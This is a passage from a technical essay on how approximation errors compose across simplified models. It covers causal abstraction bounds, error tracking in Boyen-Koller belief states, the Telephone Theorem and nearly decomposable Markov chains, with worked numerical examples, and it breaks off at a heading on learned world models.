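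For q = 0.11 and s = 0.01, the noisy latent has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent that mediates as well must have a redundancy error of at least 0.5 bits, 100 times as much. The difference arises because the noisy latent is a copy of X₁ one time in a hundred and a constant otherwise, while a deterministic latent must always be one or the other. If we allow 0.005 bits of extra mediation error, the constant latent qualifies, and its total error of 0.5 bits equals that of the noisy latent.

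## Simplifying a causal model twice

The latents in the last few sections summarise observed data. People also use summaries to decide what to do, which requires predicting what happens when somebody changes the system. Causal models are built for this. A causal model has the same arrows as a Bayes net, but each variable also has a mechanism, a rule that sets its value from the values of its direct causes, possibly with some randomness. An intervention, written do(T = 20), replaces the mechanism of T with the constant 20 and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

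Suppose an air conditioner affects a thermometer's reading. When nobody interferes, a low reading is evidence that the air conditioner is on. But somebody who holds a lighter next to the thermometer changes the reading without changing the air conditioner. A causal model therefore contains one distribution for when nobody interferes, called the observational distribution, and one for each intervention.

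### When a coarse causal model abstracts a fine one

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the climate of the equatorial Pacific as an example. The fine model contains the wind speed and sea surface temperature at every point of a grid, and the winds influence the temperatures. The coarse model has one variable for the overall wind pattern and one for the overall temperature pattern. Each variable takes only a few values, and El Niño is one of the values of the temperature variable. A map τ translates every state of the fine model into a state of the coarse model.

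The coarse model is an exact abstraction if two procedures always give the same result. The first is to intervene on the winds in the fine model, compute the temperatures and translate them with τ. The second is to translate the intervention and then run the coarse model. Because the results must match for every permitted intervention, two wind fields with the same coarse label must lead to the same coarse temperature pattern.

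Some coarse interventions are ambiguous. Total cholesterol, for example, is the sum of several components with different effects on health, so the effect of raising it depends on which component rises. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald require the modeller to specify a probability distribution over the fine interventions, such as diets, that could carry out each coarse one. Other coarse interventions may be meaningless. Beckers and colleagues doubt that anyone can change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant.

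Researchers have proposed several definitions of causal abstraction and have not agreed on which one suits which purpose. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that many of them are versions of the same two-route rule. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact abstractions compose, meaning that one exact transformation followed by another is also exact. But exact abstractions are rare in practice, as *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) notes, so modellers need to know how errors behave when approximate abstractions are composed.

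### Two air conditioners

Rischel and Weichwald's example has two air conditioners, A₁ and A₂, each with settings from 1 to 100, and a room temperature T, also on a scale from 1 to 100. In the full model M, both settings influence the temperature, and a temperature of n has a probability proportional to

- 1/n² if both air conditioners are at 100,
- 1/n³ if A₁ is at 100 and A₂ is not,
- 1/100ⁿ if A₁ is not at 100.

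When nobody intervenes, all settings are equally likely and independent of each other. The modeller first removes the arrow from A₂ to T to get the model M′, then removes the arrow from A₁ to T to get M″. The modeller fits each simplified model to the remaining relationships as closely as possible, so M′ still has the correct distribution of T for each setting of A₁, and M″ has the correct overall distribution of T.

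Now somebody sets both air conditioners to 100. The KL divergence between the temperatures that M and M′ predict is 0.22, and for M′ and M″ it is 0.39. These figures use natural logarithms, so one unit is 1.44 bits. If the errors added, the divergence between M and M″ would be at most 0.61, but it is 1.52.

The predictions themselves show where the excess comes from:

| Model | T = 1 | T = 2 or 3 | T = 4 or more |
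|---|---|---|---|
| M, both influences | 61.2% | 22.1% | 16.8% |
| M′, only A₁ | 83.0% | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| M″, neither | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.035% |

M″ makes temperatures of 4 or more about 100 times less likely than M′ does. The divergence between M′ and M″ charges ln 100, or about 4.6, for each such temperature, but weights the charge by how often these temperatures occur under M′, which is only 3.5 per cent of the time. They contribute 0.16 to the total. Under M they occur 16.8 per cent of the time, so the same charge contributes 0.77. In general,

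D(M||M″) = D(M||M′) + Σ M(t) ln( M′(t)/M″(t) ).

If the weights in the last sum were M′(t), the sum would be D(M′||M″), which is 0.39. With the weights M(t) it is 1.30.

This failure depends on the intervention. Without it, the KL divergence over all three variables is I(T;A₂|A₁) from M to M′, I(T;A₁) from M′ to M″, and I(T;A₁A₂) from M to M″. By the chain rule, the last is the sum of the other two, as in the Bayes net derivations. The errors of the two steps are also tiny, about 0.00003 and 0.0064 bits, because both air conditioners are at 100 only one time in 10,000. A modeller who checked the simplifications against data collected without interventions would see two negligible errors that add up. The intervention selects the rare setting, and no chain rule links the errors for a single setting.

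### Small steps with an unlimited total

Rischel and Weichwald prove that for any ε > 0, however small, and any K, however large, there are three distributions on a finite set such that each step has a divergence below ε and the total divergence exceeds K.

The construction begins with three distributions over the whole numbers: a detailed one proportional to 1/n², an intermediate one proportional to 1/n³ and a simple one equal to 1/2ⁿ. The divergence from the detailed distribution to the intermediate one is finite. For either of these two, the logarithm of its ratio to the simple distribution grows roughly in proportion to n. The average of n is finite under the intermediate distribution but infinite under the detailed one, so the second step also has a finite divergence, while the total divergence from detailed to simple is infinite. Blending the detailed and simple distributions increasingly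 with the intermediate one shrinks the divergence of each step below ε, but the total stays infinite. Grouping all numbers above N into one outcome then makes both the set and the total finite, and the total still exceeds K if N is large enough.

The same effect occurs with only two outcomes. Suppose a component's probability of failure is one in a thousand in a detailed model, one in 100 million in a simpler model, and 2^(−1,000,000) in the simplest. The divergences of the two steps are about 0.015 and 0.010 bits, but the divergence from the detailed model to the simplest is about 1,000 bits. This is because the detailed model gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to an event whose surprisal is a million bits under the simplest one.

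### An error that adds

The remedy in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* is to measure each step with the Jensen-Shannon distance and to take the largest value over all interventions on the coarse model. The errors of successive abstractions then add:

error(M to M″) ≤ error(M to M′) + error(M′ to M″).

For the air conditioners, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37, within the bound of 0.42.

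The proof of the bound compares three ways to predict the result of a fixed intervention on M″. The first runs M″ directly. The second translates the intervention down to M′, runs M′ and translates the result back up. The third translates the intervention down to M, runs M and translates the result up through both levels. By definition, the first two predictions differ by at most the error of the step from M′ to M″.

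The predictions that use M′ and M differ only in the middle, where M takes the place of M′. The error of the step from M to M′ bounds this difference at the level of M′. Translating both results up to M″ applies the same processing to two distributions, which cannot increase the Jensen-Shannon distance between them. By the triangle inequality, the total error is then at most the sum of the errors of the two steps. The worst case matters because translating an intervention on M″ down to M′ may produce a random mixture of interventions. The error for a mixture is never larger than the error for its worst member, but it could easily be larger than the error for an intervention that the modeller happened to test.

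Rischel and Weichwald express this in the language of category theory, the mathematics of things that can be composed. A category has objects and arrows, and an arrow from M to M′ followed by one from M′ to M″ gives an arrow from M to M″. Here the objects are causal models, the arrows are simplifications, and each arrow has an error. This framing shows that the proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and never increases when the same processing is applied to both distributions. Total variation distance also meets both conditions. For the air conditioners, the two simplifications have total variation errors of 0.22 and 0.16, and the combined simplification has an error of 0.38, exactly their sum.

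The result also lets a modeller reason about reality, even though nobody has an exact model of it. Rischel and Weichwald describe a game in which one player chooses an intervention and flips a coin to decide whether to carry it out in the real world or simulate it in the model. The other player sees the outcome and states how likely it is to be real. With a suitable scoring rule, the best average score in bits is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model and reality, so experimenters could in principle measure this distance. If a detailed model is within 0.10 of reality and a simplification has an error of 0.05, the simplified model is within 0.15 of reality, and nobody has to repeat the experiments. This assumes that people carry out the coarse interventions in the way the modeller specified.

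When a distance has a maximum value, a sum of errors can exceed it. The Jensen-Shannon distance is at most 0.83 with natural logarithms, as in the figures above. Four steps like those of the air conditioners would bring the bound on the total error to about that level, where it is uninformative. Smaller steps only delay this. As with the links of a quantum chain, the bound adds the square root of each step's divergence, so 100 steps with a divergence of 0.0001 bits each bring it to the maximum.

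### Checks that do not combine

The additive bound concerns abstractions stacked on top of each other. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, confirm that errors add in this setting. They also show that a modeller can't always verify a single abstraction by testing a few interventions and inferring that the rest are accurate. They give two cases where this piecewise check fails even though every piece has zero error.

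What they call vertical composition joins checks along a causal path. Errors can arise when the coarse model is a chain, X → Y → Z, but the real system also has a direct arrow from X to Z. The coarse model can then predict the effects of X on Y and of Y on Z perfectly and still be wrong about the effect of X on Z. In an extreme case, X is a switch that is on half the time, Z is a lamp wired to the switch, and Y is a fan that runs half the time and affects nothing. If somebody sets the switch, the fan runs half the time in both the real system and the coarse model. If somebody sets the fan, the lamp is on half the time in both. But if somebody turns the switch on, the real lamp is always on, while the coarse model still gives it a one-half chance of being on.

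Product composition combines checks on separate causes. In the system that Zennaro and colleagues describe, a shared source of noise influences two variables, which both influence an outcome. The coarse model leaves out the source and builds its noise into the mechanism for the outcome. When an intervention fixes only one of the variables, some of the noise still reaches the outcome through the other, so the coarse model can be right. When an intervention fixes both, none of the noise reaches the outcome, but the coarse model still includes it.

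A staircase light with two switches behaves this way. The light is on when the switches are in different positions, and a timer normally sets both switches by flipping one coin. If a person sets one switch, the timer still controls the other, so the light is on half the time, and a coarse model that treats the light as a coin flip is right. If the person sets both, their positions determine whether the light is on, and the coarse model is as wrong as it was about the lamp. In both examples, its Jensen-Shannon distance from the truth is 0.56 (using base-2 logarithms).

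These cases don't contradict the additive bound, because the error it bounds is a maximum over all interventions, including joint ones. But they do mean that finding this maximum takes a lot of computation. A full check has to cover every pair of sets of variables, one to intervene on and one to observe. With 10 coarse variables there are 57,002 such pairs, and with 20 there are about 3.5 billion.

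When the two models share the same variables, comparing mechanisms avoids most of this work. Suppose we turn one model into the other by replacing its mechanisms one at a time. Each replacement changes the result of any intervention by at most the largest distance between the old and new mechanisms over all input values, because everything downstream processes both versions in the same way. If ten mechanisms each differ by at most 0.02, every interventional prediction is within 0.2. The lamp fails this check because its true mechanism depends on the switch. Lorenz and Tull develop an exact version for models at different levels. Their mechanism-level abstraction requires each coarse mechanism to match a combination of fine ones, which is stricter than requiring the right answers to a list of interventions.

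A small error doesn't make an abstraction useful, either. In one of Zennaro and colleagues' examples, a laboratory simplifies its model of smoking and lung cancer to two variables, with an error of 0.385. Merging everything into a single variable reduces the error to zero, because no effect is left to predict. The constant latent was perfectly redundant for the same reason. Zennaro and colleagues therefore add measures of how much information an abstraction loses, and these obey the triangle inequality too. The total error can also be smaller than the first step's error, because a later abstraction may undo an earlier mistake.

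### Approximating and abstracting in different orders

Beckers and colleagues treat approximation and abstraction as separate operations. An approximation replaces a model with a slightly different one at the same level, and an exact abstraction moves up a level without error. They ask whether a given approximate abstraction can be split into an approximation and an exact abstraction, and prove results about how hard this is to determine.

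The error depends on a distance between outcomes that the modeller chooses, such as a difference in degrees. This lets the modeller decide which mistakes matter, but it also makes it important whether the model is approximated or coarsened first. Suppose a fine model predicts 20.005 degrees, an approximation of it predicts 19.995, and the coarse model records only whether the temperature is above 20. The two predictions differ by a hundredth of a degree, but the coarse model records "yes" for one and "no" for the other.

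Rischel and Weichwald show that errors of this kind compose if no translation between levels increases the distance between two outcomes. Averaging satisfies this condition, but a threshold doesn't. They prefer an information-theoretic distance, partly because defining a distance between coarse outcomes requires the modeller to decide how much each newly introduced variable matters. Under the Jensen-Shannon distance, a threshold also satisfies the condition, but only because two models that predict 19.995 and 20.005 with certainty are already as far apart as possible.

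### Averaging over interventions

A maximum over all interventions is hard to estimate by sampling. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, instead propose an average over randomly drawn interventions, which they call the causal abstraction error. They prove that it also adds. For a fine model A, an intermediate model B and a coarse model C, with total variation as the distance,

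error(A to C) ≤ error(A to B) + error(B to C).

If the step from A to B is exact, the two sides are equal.

Unlike the worst-case version, the proof requires that interventions drawn at random on A and translated up to B have the same distribution as the interventions used to test the step from B to C. This holds, for example, if all interventions are equally likely at each level and every coarse value corresponds to the same number of fine values.

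One of the paper's own systems, a network of genes that divides a fly embryo into segments, violates that condition. A signal in the network has three levels, 0, 1 and 2, and the coarse model counts it as active only at level 2. If the three levels are equally likely, the signal is inactive two times in three, but a test that treats the two coarse values as equally likely makes it inactive half the time. Suppose a still coarser model is off by 0.3 whenever the signal is inactive and correct otherwise, and the step below it is exact. Tested on its own, the new step has an average error of 0.15. When interventions are drawn from the finest model, the total error is 0.20, which is more than the sum of the errors of the two steps. The condition is likely to fail whenever different teams choose their own interventions to test different layers. Drawing the coarse interventions in the proportions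 that the fine ones produce restores the bound.

Méloux and colleagues also give a version for KL divergence, with an extra term that bounds how far the total error can exceed the sum of the two steps' errors. This term is at most twice the total variation between M and M′, multiplied by the largest logarithm of the ratio between M′ and M″. For both air conditioners at 100, that is 2 × 0.22 × 4.6, or about 2.0, and the actual excess is 0.9. If the ratio has a fixed limit, Pinsker's inequality makes the extra term scale with the square root of a step's error. Without such a limit, the term can be arbitrarily large, as in the construction with 1/2ⁿ.

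### Ten simulated systems

The same paper tests more than 30 ways to score an abstraction on ten simulated systems, including a gas, predators and their prey, electronic circuits, a small transformer and the MOS 6502 processor. Each system has an accepted coarse explanation and deliberately broken versions of it. Scores that compare only outputs, information content or sensitivity to inputs did not reliably separate the valid explanations from the broken ones. Scores based on causal abstraction did much better.

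Six smaller experiments target specific faults. In one, the fine model doubles its input and then adds 3, while the coarse model triples the input and compensates later, so the final output is always right even though the intermediate variable is wrong. In another, two variables that the coarse model ignores can turn the output on when they differ. Only the versions of the new score that also disturb the ignored variables detected all six faults. Without this disturbance, the score missed the pair of ignored variables and a hidden resource that affected the prey. Most of the ten larger systems have no ignored variables, so the evidence for this part of the method comes mainly from the small experiments.

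For the gas, the fine model simulates 128 particles and the coarse model is an equation that predicts pressure from volume and temperature. At low density, the ideal gas law has an error of 0.023, and the Van der Waals equation, which accounts for the particles' size and attraction, has an error of 0.014. As density rises, the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate first, and above a density of 0.45 in the simulation's units both equations fail, with errors near 1. When the equations predict volume or temperature instead of pressure, the ideal gas law has the smaller error at low density. An abstraction's error therefore applies only to a particular range of conditions and set of interventions, and adding errors measured under different conditions gives no guarantee about the composed error.

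The experiments test single abstractions more than chains. The processor has three levels (transistors, logic gates and instructions), but Méloux and colleagues scored each pair of levels separately. All three levels also have the same register values, so moving up a level discards none of the detail being compared.

About 30 random interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations, but rare faults take more. In a transformer that ranks the items of a list, the broken explanation was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. The error in the air conditioner example is much harder to detect. If both settings are drawn at random, the step from M to M′ has an average error of about 0.00004 in total variation, but its worst error is 0.22. A tester would need about 30,000 draws for a 95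 per cent chance of trying the worst setting at least once, but someone using the model to plan how to make the room as warm as possible would choose that setting straight away.

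## Tracking weakly coupled processes through time

The error bounds for rebuilt chains and stacked causal models grow with every step, because nothing in their proofs removes old errors. But in a noisy process, the influence of past states gradually fades, so an error about the state at one time has less and less effect on predictions of later states. If that influence fades quickly enough, a modeller can simplify the description at every step indefinitely, and the total error stays below a fixed bound.

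Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, proved this for programs that monitor a changing system, such as freeway traffic, through imperfect sensors. The program keeps a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the system's possible states given all the readings so far. A belief state over 10 yes-or-no variables takes 1,024 probabilities, and one over 40 takes about a trillion. Even when cars barely affect each other, any two of them soon share some influence in the past, so the exact belief state contains correlations between all the cars, however faint, and can't be reduced to a short list of separate distributions.

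### Simplifying after every step

Boyen and Koller divide the variables into clusters, such as one per car, and repeat three operations:

1. Predict. Run the current belief state one step forward through the model of the system.
2. Update. Condition the result on the new sensor readings.
3. Simplify. Keep each cluster's own distribution and treat the clusters as independent.

The last operation discards correlations that the step just created. To bound the resulting error, we track the KL divergence from the exact belief state to the program's, starting with the prediction step.

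The key quantity is the mixing rate γ. Take any two states s and s′ and add up the probability that their next-state distributions have in common. The smallest such overlap is

γ = min over s, s′ of Σ min( P(u|s), P(u|s′) ),

where the sum runs over next states u. A switch that flips with probability 0.05 has an overlap of 0.05 on each position, so γ = 0.1. The prediction step multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − γ.

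The proof is simplest when the next-state distributions from all states overlap in the same place. With probability γ, the process then draws its next state from a fixed distribution, regardless of its current state. We can split the step into two stages. The first replaces the current state with the label "forgotten" with probability γ and otherwise keeps it, and the second draws the next state from the result. Both beliefs give "forgotten" the same probability, so it contributes nothing to the divergence, and the first stage scales all their other probabilities by 1 − γ. The divergence after the first stage is therefore exactly 1 − γ times the original, and the second stage, like any processing, cannot increase it. Boyen and Koller show that a similar split still exists for any two given beliefs when different pairs of states overlap in different places.

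On average, the update step does not increase the divergence between the two beliefs. Both use the same sensor model, so their divergence over the state and the next reading together equals their divergence over the state alone. By the chain rule, this is the sum of the divergence between their predictions of the reading and the average divergence that remains after seeing it. Neither term is negative, so the average remaining divergence cannot exceed the original. A particular unlikely reading can still greatly increase the divergence, so the final bound is an average over readings.

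The simplification adds an error of at most ε. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so Boyen and Koller define ε as the increase in divergence from the exact belief state, which makes the errors add by definition. The program doesn't have the exact belief state, so it cannot measure this increase, but it can check a stricter condition. If simplifying lowers no state's probability by more than 0.69 per cent, ε is at most 0.01 bits.

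Together, the three operations give

new error ≤ (1 − γ) · old error + ε.

If the old error is at most ε/γ, the right side is at most ε/γ − ε + ε, which equals ε/γ. So if a program starts with the correct belief state, its average error never exceeds ε/γ. For ε = 0.01 bits and γ = 0.1, this bound is 0.1 bits, whereas adding ε at every step would allow an error of 10 bits after 1,000 steps.

### Many parts and their connections

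The mixing rate of a large system can be far lower than those of its parts. Suppose ten independent switches each flip with probability 0.05. If one belief has all of them on and another has all of them off, at least five switches must flip in one of the two cases for the states to coincide. The overlap is about 0.00007, which raises the error bound to 150 bits. By comparison, ignoring the sensors and treating all 1,024 states as equally likely would give an error of at most 10 bits.

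Boyen and Koller avoid this collapse by using the fact that the program's belief state treats the parts as independent, although the exact belief state may contain any correlations. For two independent processes X and Y, the divergence from the exact belief state is then the sum of the error about X alone, the error about Y alone, and the true dependence I(X;Y). Each error shrinks at its own process's rate. The dependence shrinks too, because it is an average divergence between beliefs about one process with and without knowledge of the other. The total error therefore shrinks at least at the rate of the slowest process, so the rate for the ten switches is again 0.1.

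Connections between the parts weaken the guarantee. If each part depends on at most r parts and influences at most q, counting itself, and each has a mixing rate of at least γ, the rate for the whole system is at least

(γ/r)^q.

The exponent is needed because a part's old state stops having an effect only when none of the q parts it influences still depend on it. With γ = 0.1 and r = q = 2, the rate is 0.0025, so if each simplification adds 0.01 bits of error, the ceiling on the accumulated error is 4 bits.

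### Traffic and a water plant

Boyen and Koller tested the method on a model of freeway traffic whose belief state has 10 variables, in two loosely connected groups of five. Treating the groups as independent made each step 15 times faster. Over 1,000 steps, the divergence averaged 0.0007 nats and peaked at 0.065 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), with no upward trend. On a model of a water purification plant with three clusters, the method ran 31 times faster than exact tracking, with an average error of 0.006 over 3,000 steps. Letting the clusters overlap reduced the average error to 0.0015 but also reduced the speed-up to a factor of 13.

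They also compared three ways of dividing the traffic variables:

| Cluster sizes | Guaranteed mixing rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 |
| 3, 2, 4, 1 (splitting the fives) | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 |
| 3, 3, 4 (ignoring the model's structure) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The theory correctly predicts that the last division is the worst, but its numerical bound is almost useless. At a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸, an error could take 17 million steps to halve, and the total error is only guaranteed to stay below 25 million times ε. For a run of 1,000 steps, simply adding the error from each step gives a much tighter bound of 1,000 times ε. Errors in the real system evidently shrink far faster than the worst pair of states suggests.

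Sensor readings account for part of the difference. Without them, the error settled smoothly to a constant. Adding them made the error fluctuate more but typically made its average much lower. The proof leaves out this benefit because it drops the divergence between the two predictions of each reading.

*The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2007) keeps that term and does not require the system to mix. It studies a program whose model of the system is slightly wrong. Its "value of observation", v, is the smallest possible ratio of the distance between the readings two beliefs predict to the distance between the beliefs themselves. It is 1 if the sensors reveal the state and 0 if two different beliefs predict identical readings. When v is above zero, the average error is again bounded, provided that the program blends a little of the uniform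 distribution into its belief at every step, which keeps it from becoming too confident to correct itself.

This ceiling scales roughly with the square root of the error per step. For a two-state system and a sensor that is right 95 per cent of the time (v = 0.9), a model error of 0.0001 natural units per step gives a ceiling of 0.21. Making the model error a hundred times smaller lowers the ceiling only to 0.03. An engineer can often add better sensors but usually can't change the system's mixing rate. A planner that rolls a model forward has no future readings to correct its predictions, so only mixing can limit the error.

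### What weak interaction means

The first paper bounds the accumulated error in terms of ε but leaves ε itself to intuition. Boyen and Koller (1999), in *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems*, relate it to the strength of the interactions. Dropping the correlations between clusters costs exactly the dependence between them, which splits into one mutual information for each division of a group of clusters into two. If two groups start a step independent, the dependence they acquire is at most

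3 · log₂(number of joint states) · (largest influence),

where the influence is the most that changing one group's state can move the other's next-state distribution in total variation. For two groups with ten yes-or-no variables between them and an influence of 0.001, simplifying costs at most 0.03 bits per step.

This bound limits the divergence from the program's own belief before simplifying, while the ε in the ceiling refers to the exact belief state. Boyen and Koller expected these two beliefs to be close when tracking is going well but had not yet proved it, so the bound and the ceiling don't combine into a complete guarantee.

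In some systems, the parts interact strongly through a shared variable that changes slowly. Cars all respond to the overall traffic load, for example, so a program can treat them as independent given the load. The extra error is the uncertainty about the old load given the new one, plus the uncertainty about the new load given the old one. For a load that is either light or heavy and switches on average once every thousand steps, this adds about 0.023 bits.

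Other systems interact strongly but rarely, as when one car cuts in front of another. The program can then track the two cars jointly until the correlation fades. If each has a mixing rate of 0.1, their dependence shrinks by at least 19 per cent per step, so 33 steps are enough to reduce it from 10 bits to 0.01 bits, not counting any dependence added by their continuing weak interaction.

Pfeffer (2006), in *Approximate Separability for Weak Interaction in Dynamic Systems*, considers these bounds too weak to reflect how well the method works, and asks a different question. A user often cares only about the separate belief for each part, and those beliefs can be right even when the parts are far from independent. Suppose the next state Z of some part depends on the current states X and Y through a mixture:

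P(Z|X,Y) = w · P₁(Z|X) + (1 − w) · P₂(Z|Y).

Pfeffer calls such a rule separable. For example, a driver follows a separable rule if they choose at random, at each moment, whether to keep their current speed or copy the car in front. Averaging the formula over X and Y requires only their separate distributions, so ignoring the correlation between them causes no error in predicting Z. The staircase light with two switches is the opposite extreme, because knowing the position of one switch doesn't help us predict the light unless we also know the position of the other.

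A rule is approximately separable to degree α if it follows a separable rule a fraction α of the time and an arbitrary rule otherwise. Many ordinary systems are approximately separable. For example, a variable that keeps its value with probability at least 0.9, whatever the other variables do, is separable to a degree of at least 0.9, because copying its own old value is a separable rule.

Sensor readings break this exactness, because inferring X from a reading about Y requires knowing how the two are correlated. Errors still stayed low in tests on small random models with separable or approximately separable rules. The parts of these models were not unusually independent, so weak correlation doesn't explain the low errors. Pfeffer separated the sources of error and found that nearly all of it came from ignoring old correlations during prediction, an error that separable rules avoid. Pfeffer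 also proved an error bound for one special class of models, those with two hidden yes-or-no variables and one sensor. On average, the bound is less than three times the true error.

Separability can also reveal better clusters. In a model with six variables, the variables appear from the arrows to form two groups of three, but the rules are separable for three pairs that cut across those groups. Using the pairs as clusters reduced the average error in one variable's probability from 0.038 to 0.018.

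### Conserved quantities do not mix

All the guarantees based on mixing fail when the system conserves a quantity. If it conserves energy, for example, two states with different total energy can never lead to the same next state. Their overlap is zero, so γ is zero and ε/γ is infinite.

By the chain rule, the divergence between two beliefs is the divergence between their distributions for a conserved quantity K plus the average divergence about everything else given K. The second part can shrink as the system runs, but the first stays the same until a sensor reading corrects it, so any error that simplification adds to the first part accumulates. At 0.0001 bits per step, the added error reaches 0.1 bits after 1,000 steps.

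Treating parts as independent can introduce such errors immediately. Suppose a single ball moves between two boxes and is equally likely to be in either. A program that stores a separate probability for each box assigns a one-in-four chance to there being no ball and a one-in-four chance to there being two. Its error is 1 bit, and after the ball is observed in one box, it still assigns an even chance to the other box containing a ball. Tracking the boxes jointly would avoid the mistake.

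This matters for abstraction because conserved quantities often make the best summaries, as energy does for the gas. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem explains why. Suppose a message M₀ passes down a Markov chain M₁, M₂, .... By the data processing inequality, the mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) never rises as n grows, and it cannot fall below zero, so it levels off. Far down the chain, information about the message is therefore either already lost or passed on almost perfectly.

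If a step loses no information about M₀, the conditional distribution of M₀ must be the same given Mₙ as given Mₙ₊₁. This distribution is a conserved quantity, because computing it from Mₙ always gives the same result as computing it from Mₙ₊₁. It carries all the surviving information about M₀.

The theorem and the Boyen–Koller bound describe the same forgetting. If every step has a mixing rate of at least γ, each step multiplies both the information about M₀ and the error by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.1, one bit of information falls below 0.00003 bits after 100 steps. A system that quickly erases a modeller's errors therefore leaves little for a long-range summary to describe, and if information does persist, errors about it persist too.

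Chan, Lang and Jenner accept the theorem but reject Wentworth's use of it to argue that distant parts of a system interact only through low-dimensional summaries. In *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to their review, they point out that the conserved function is just the distribution P(M₀|Mₙ), and the theorem does not guarantee that this is small or easy to interpret. The theorem also holds for a chain that copies the entire message at every step, in which case the "summary" is the whole message.

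The equality may also never hold at any finite step. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an original, with a small random error in each, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. No piece's length is copied exactly, but the average length changes less with each generation because the errors cancel across more pieces. Even after infinitely many generations, the average estimates the original length as well as a single noisy copy would.

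Since the theorem concerns an infinite limit, Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest looking instead for plateaus, stretches of a finite chain where the information barely falls. Long chains must have them, because the losses at all steps together cannot exceed I(M₀;M₁). If that is 1 bit, at most 100 steps can lose 0.01 bits or more, so nearly all the steps in a chain of 1,000 links lose less. But there may be no information left by the time a plateau begins, or what remains may not correspond to a useful concept.

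### Fast parts and slow wholes

Most useful summaries change slowly compared with the details beneath them, but are not perfectly conserved. Herbert Simon and Albert Ando analysed systems with such summaries in 1961. Their standard example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The temperature evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Each room therefore settles at first almost as if it were isolated. After that, the temperatures of its cubicles change together, so one temperature per room is enough to predict how the building's temperature evolves.

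Simon called these systems nearly decomposable and argued that they are common. Boyen and Koller quote this view in support of their method. Their result on slow shared variables fits the same pattern, where the shared variable is the state of the larger system and its parts are nearly independent given that state.

If the system is a Markov chain, we can test the idea by merging its states into blocks. The chain is exactly lumpable if all states in a block have the same probabilities of moving to each block. It is approximately lumpable if every state's probabilities of moving to each block are within a small total variation distance δ of those in a coarse model that tracks only the blocks.

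At each step, ignoring the exact state within a block adds at most δ to the coarse model's error. The coarse model also multiplies the existing error by at most 1 − γ, where γ is its own mixing rate. If the coarse model starts with the correct block probabilities, its total variation error after t steps is therefore at most the smaller of tδ and δ/γ.

A fly is in a house with two identical rooms joined by a door. Each minute it moves between the door side and the window side of its room with probability 0.25. From the door side, it also has a 0.002 chance of passing to the door side of the other room. A coarse model tracks only the room and has the fly change rooms with probability 0.001 per minute. The true probability is 0.002 on the door side and 0 on the window side, so the model is off by δ = 0.001 in either case. The coarse model's mixing rate is 0.002, so the ceiling on the error is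 0.001/0.002 = 0.5, which is no better than a blind guess between the rooms.

The true error never exceeds 0.002. The fly's starting side soon has little effect on where it is, so the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel. A bound that treats each minute separately doesn't reflect this because it uses the worst case for every minute. Comparing the models once an hour accounts for the cancellation. Over an hour, δ is still only about 0.002, but γ rises to 0.113 and the ceiling drops below 0.018.

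Wentworth and Lorell use this separation of timescales as an example of a natural latent. If part of a system's state almost certainly survives for some period while the rest is almost completely scrambled, the surviving part should be an approximate natural latent between the states at the start and the end. They give no numbers, but the fly supplies some. Let the latent be the room where the fly starts, with all four positions equally likely. The starting position reveals the room exactly, which leaves two errors, in bits:

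| Time between observations | Mediation error | Redundancy error for the later position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 5 minutes | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| 1 hour | 0.00004 | 0.31 |

The fly's side of the room still links the two observations after one minute, and the fly may have changed rooms after an hour, so the best summary lies in between. A wider gap between the timescales improves it. For example, if the fly were ten times less likely to pass through the door, the redundancy error at five minutes would fall to about 0.006 bits, while the mediation error would stay at about 0.001 bits.

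The same change, making the fly ten times less likely to change rooms, would make tracking harder. Suppose that, with the original door, a program's simplifications add 0.0001 bits of error per minute. If the error concerns the fly's side, the mixing rate is about 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.0002 bits. If it concerns the room, the rate is 0.002 and the ceiling is 0.05 bits. The change would raise the ceiling for the room to 0.5 bits.

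## Learned world models with several layers

Boyen and Koller's programs start with a correct model of the freeway or the water plant and simplify only their estimate of its current state. A robot that works from camera images usually has no such model and must learn one from recorded experience. This learned world model is slightly wrong at every step, and the robot uses it to predict dozens of steps in a row.

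### Encoders, predictors and slower layers

A latent world model has two main parts. The encoder turns an image into a latent state, which is a list of numbers. The predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. To predict several steps ahead, the program feeds each prediction back into the predictor, which produces a rollout. To plan, it encodes the current image and an image of the goal, predicts the results of many action sequences, and chooses the sequence whose final latent state is closest to the goal's. The robot carries out the first few actions, takes a new picture and plans again.

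*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a slower layer. A second predictor takes one waypoint and predicts a later one directly, and an action encoder compresses the actions between them into a macro-action of a few numbers. The slow layer plans a few macro-actions towards the goal. The first state it predicts becomes a subgoal, and the fast layer searches for individual actions that reach it.

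Both layers in that design share one latent space. In *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), each layer instead computes its own latent states from those of the layer below, so upper layers can drop detail. Each upper layer's steps cover twice as much time as those of the layer below.

### From one-step errors to lost reward

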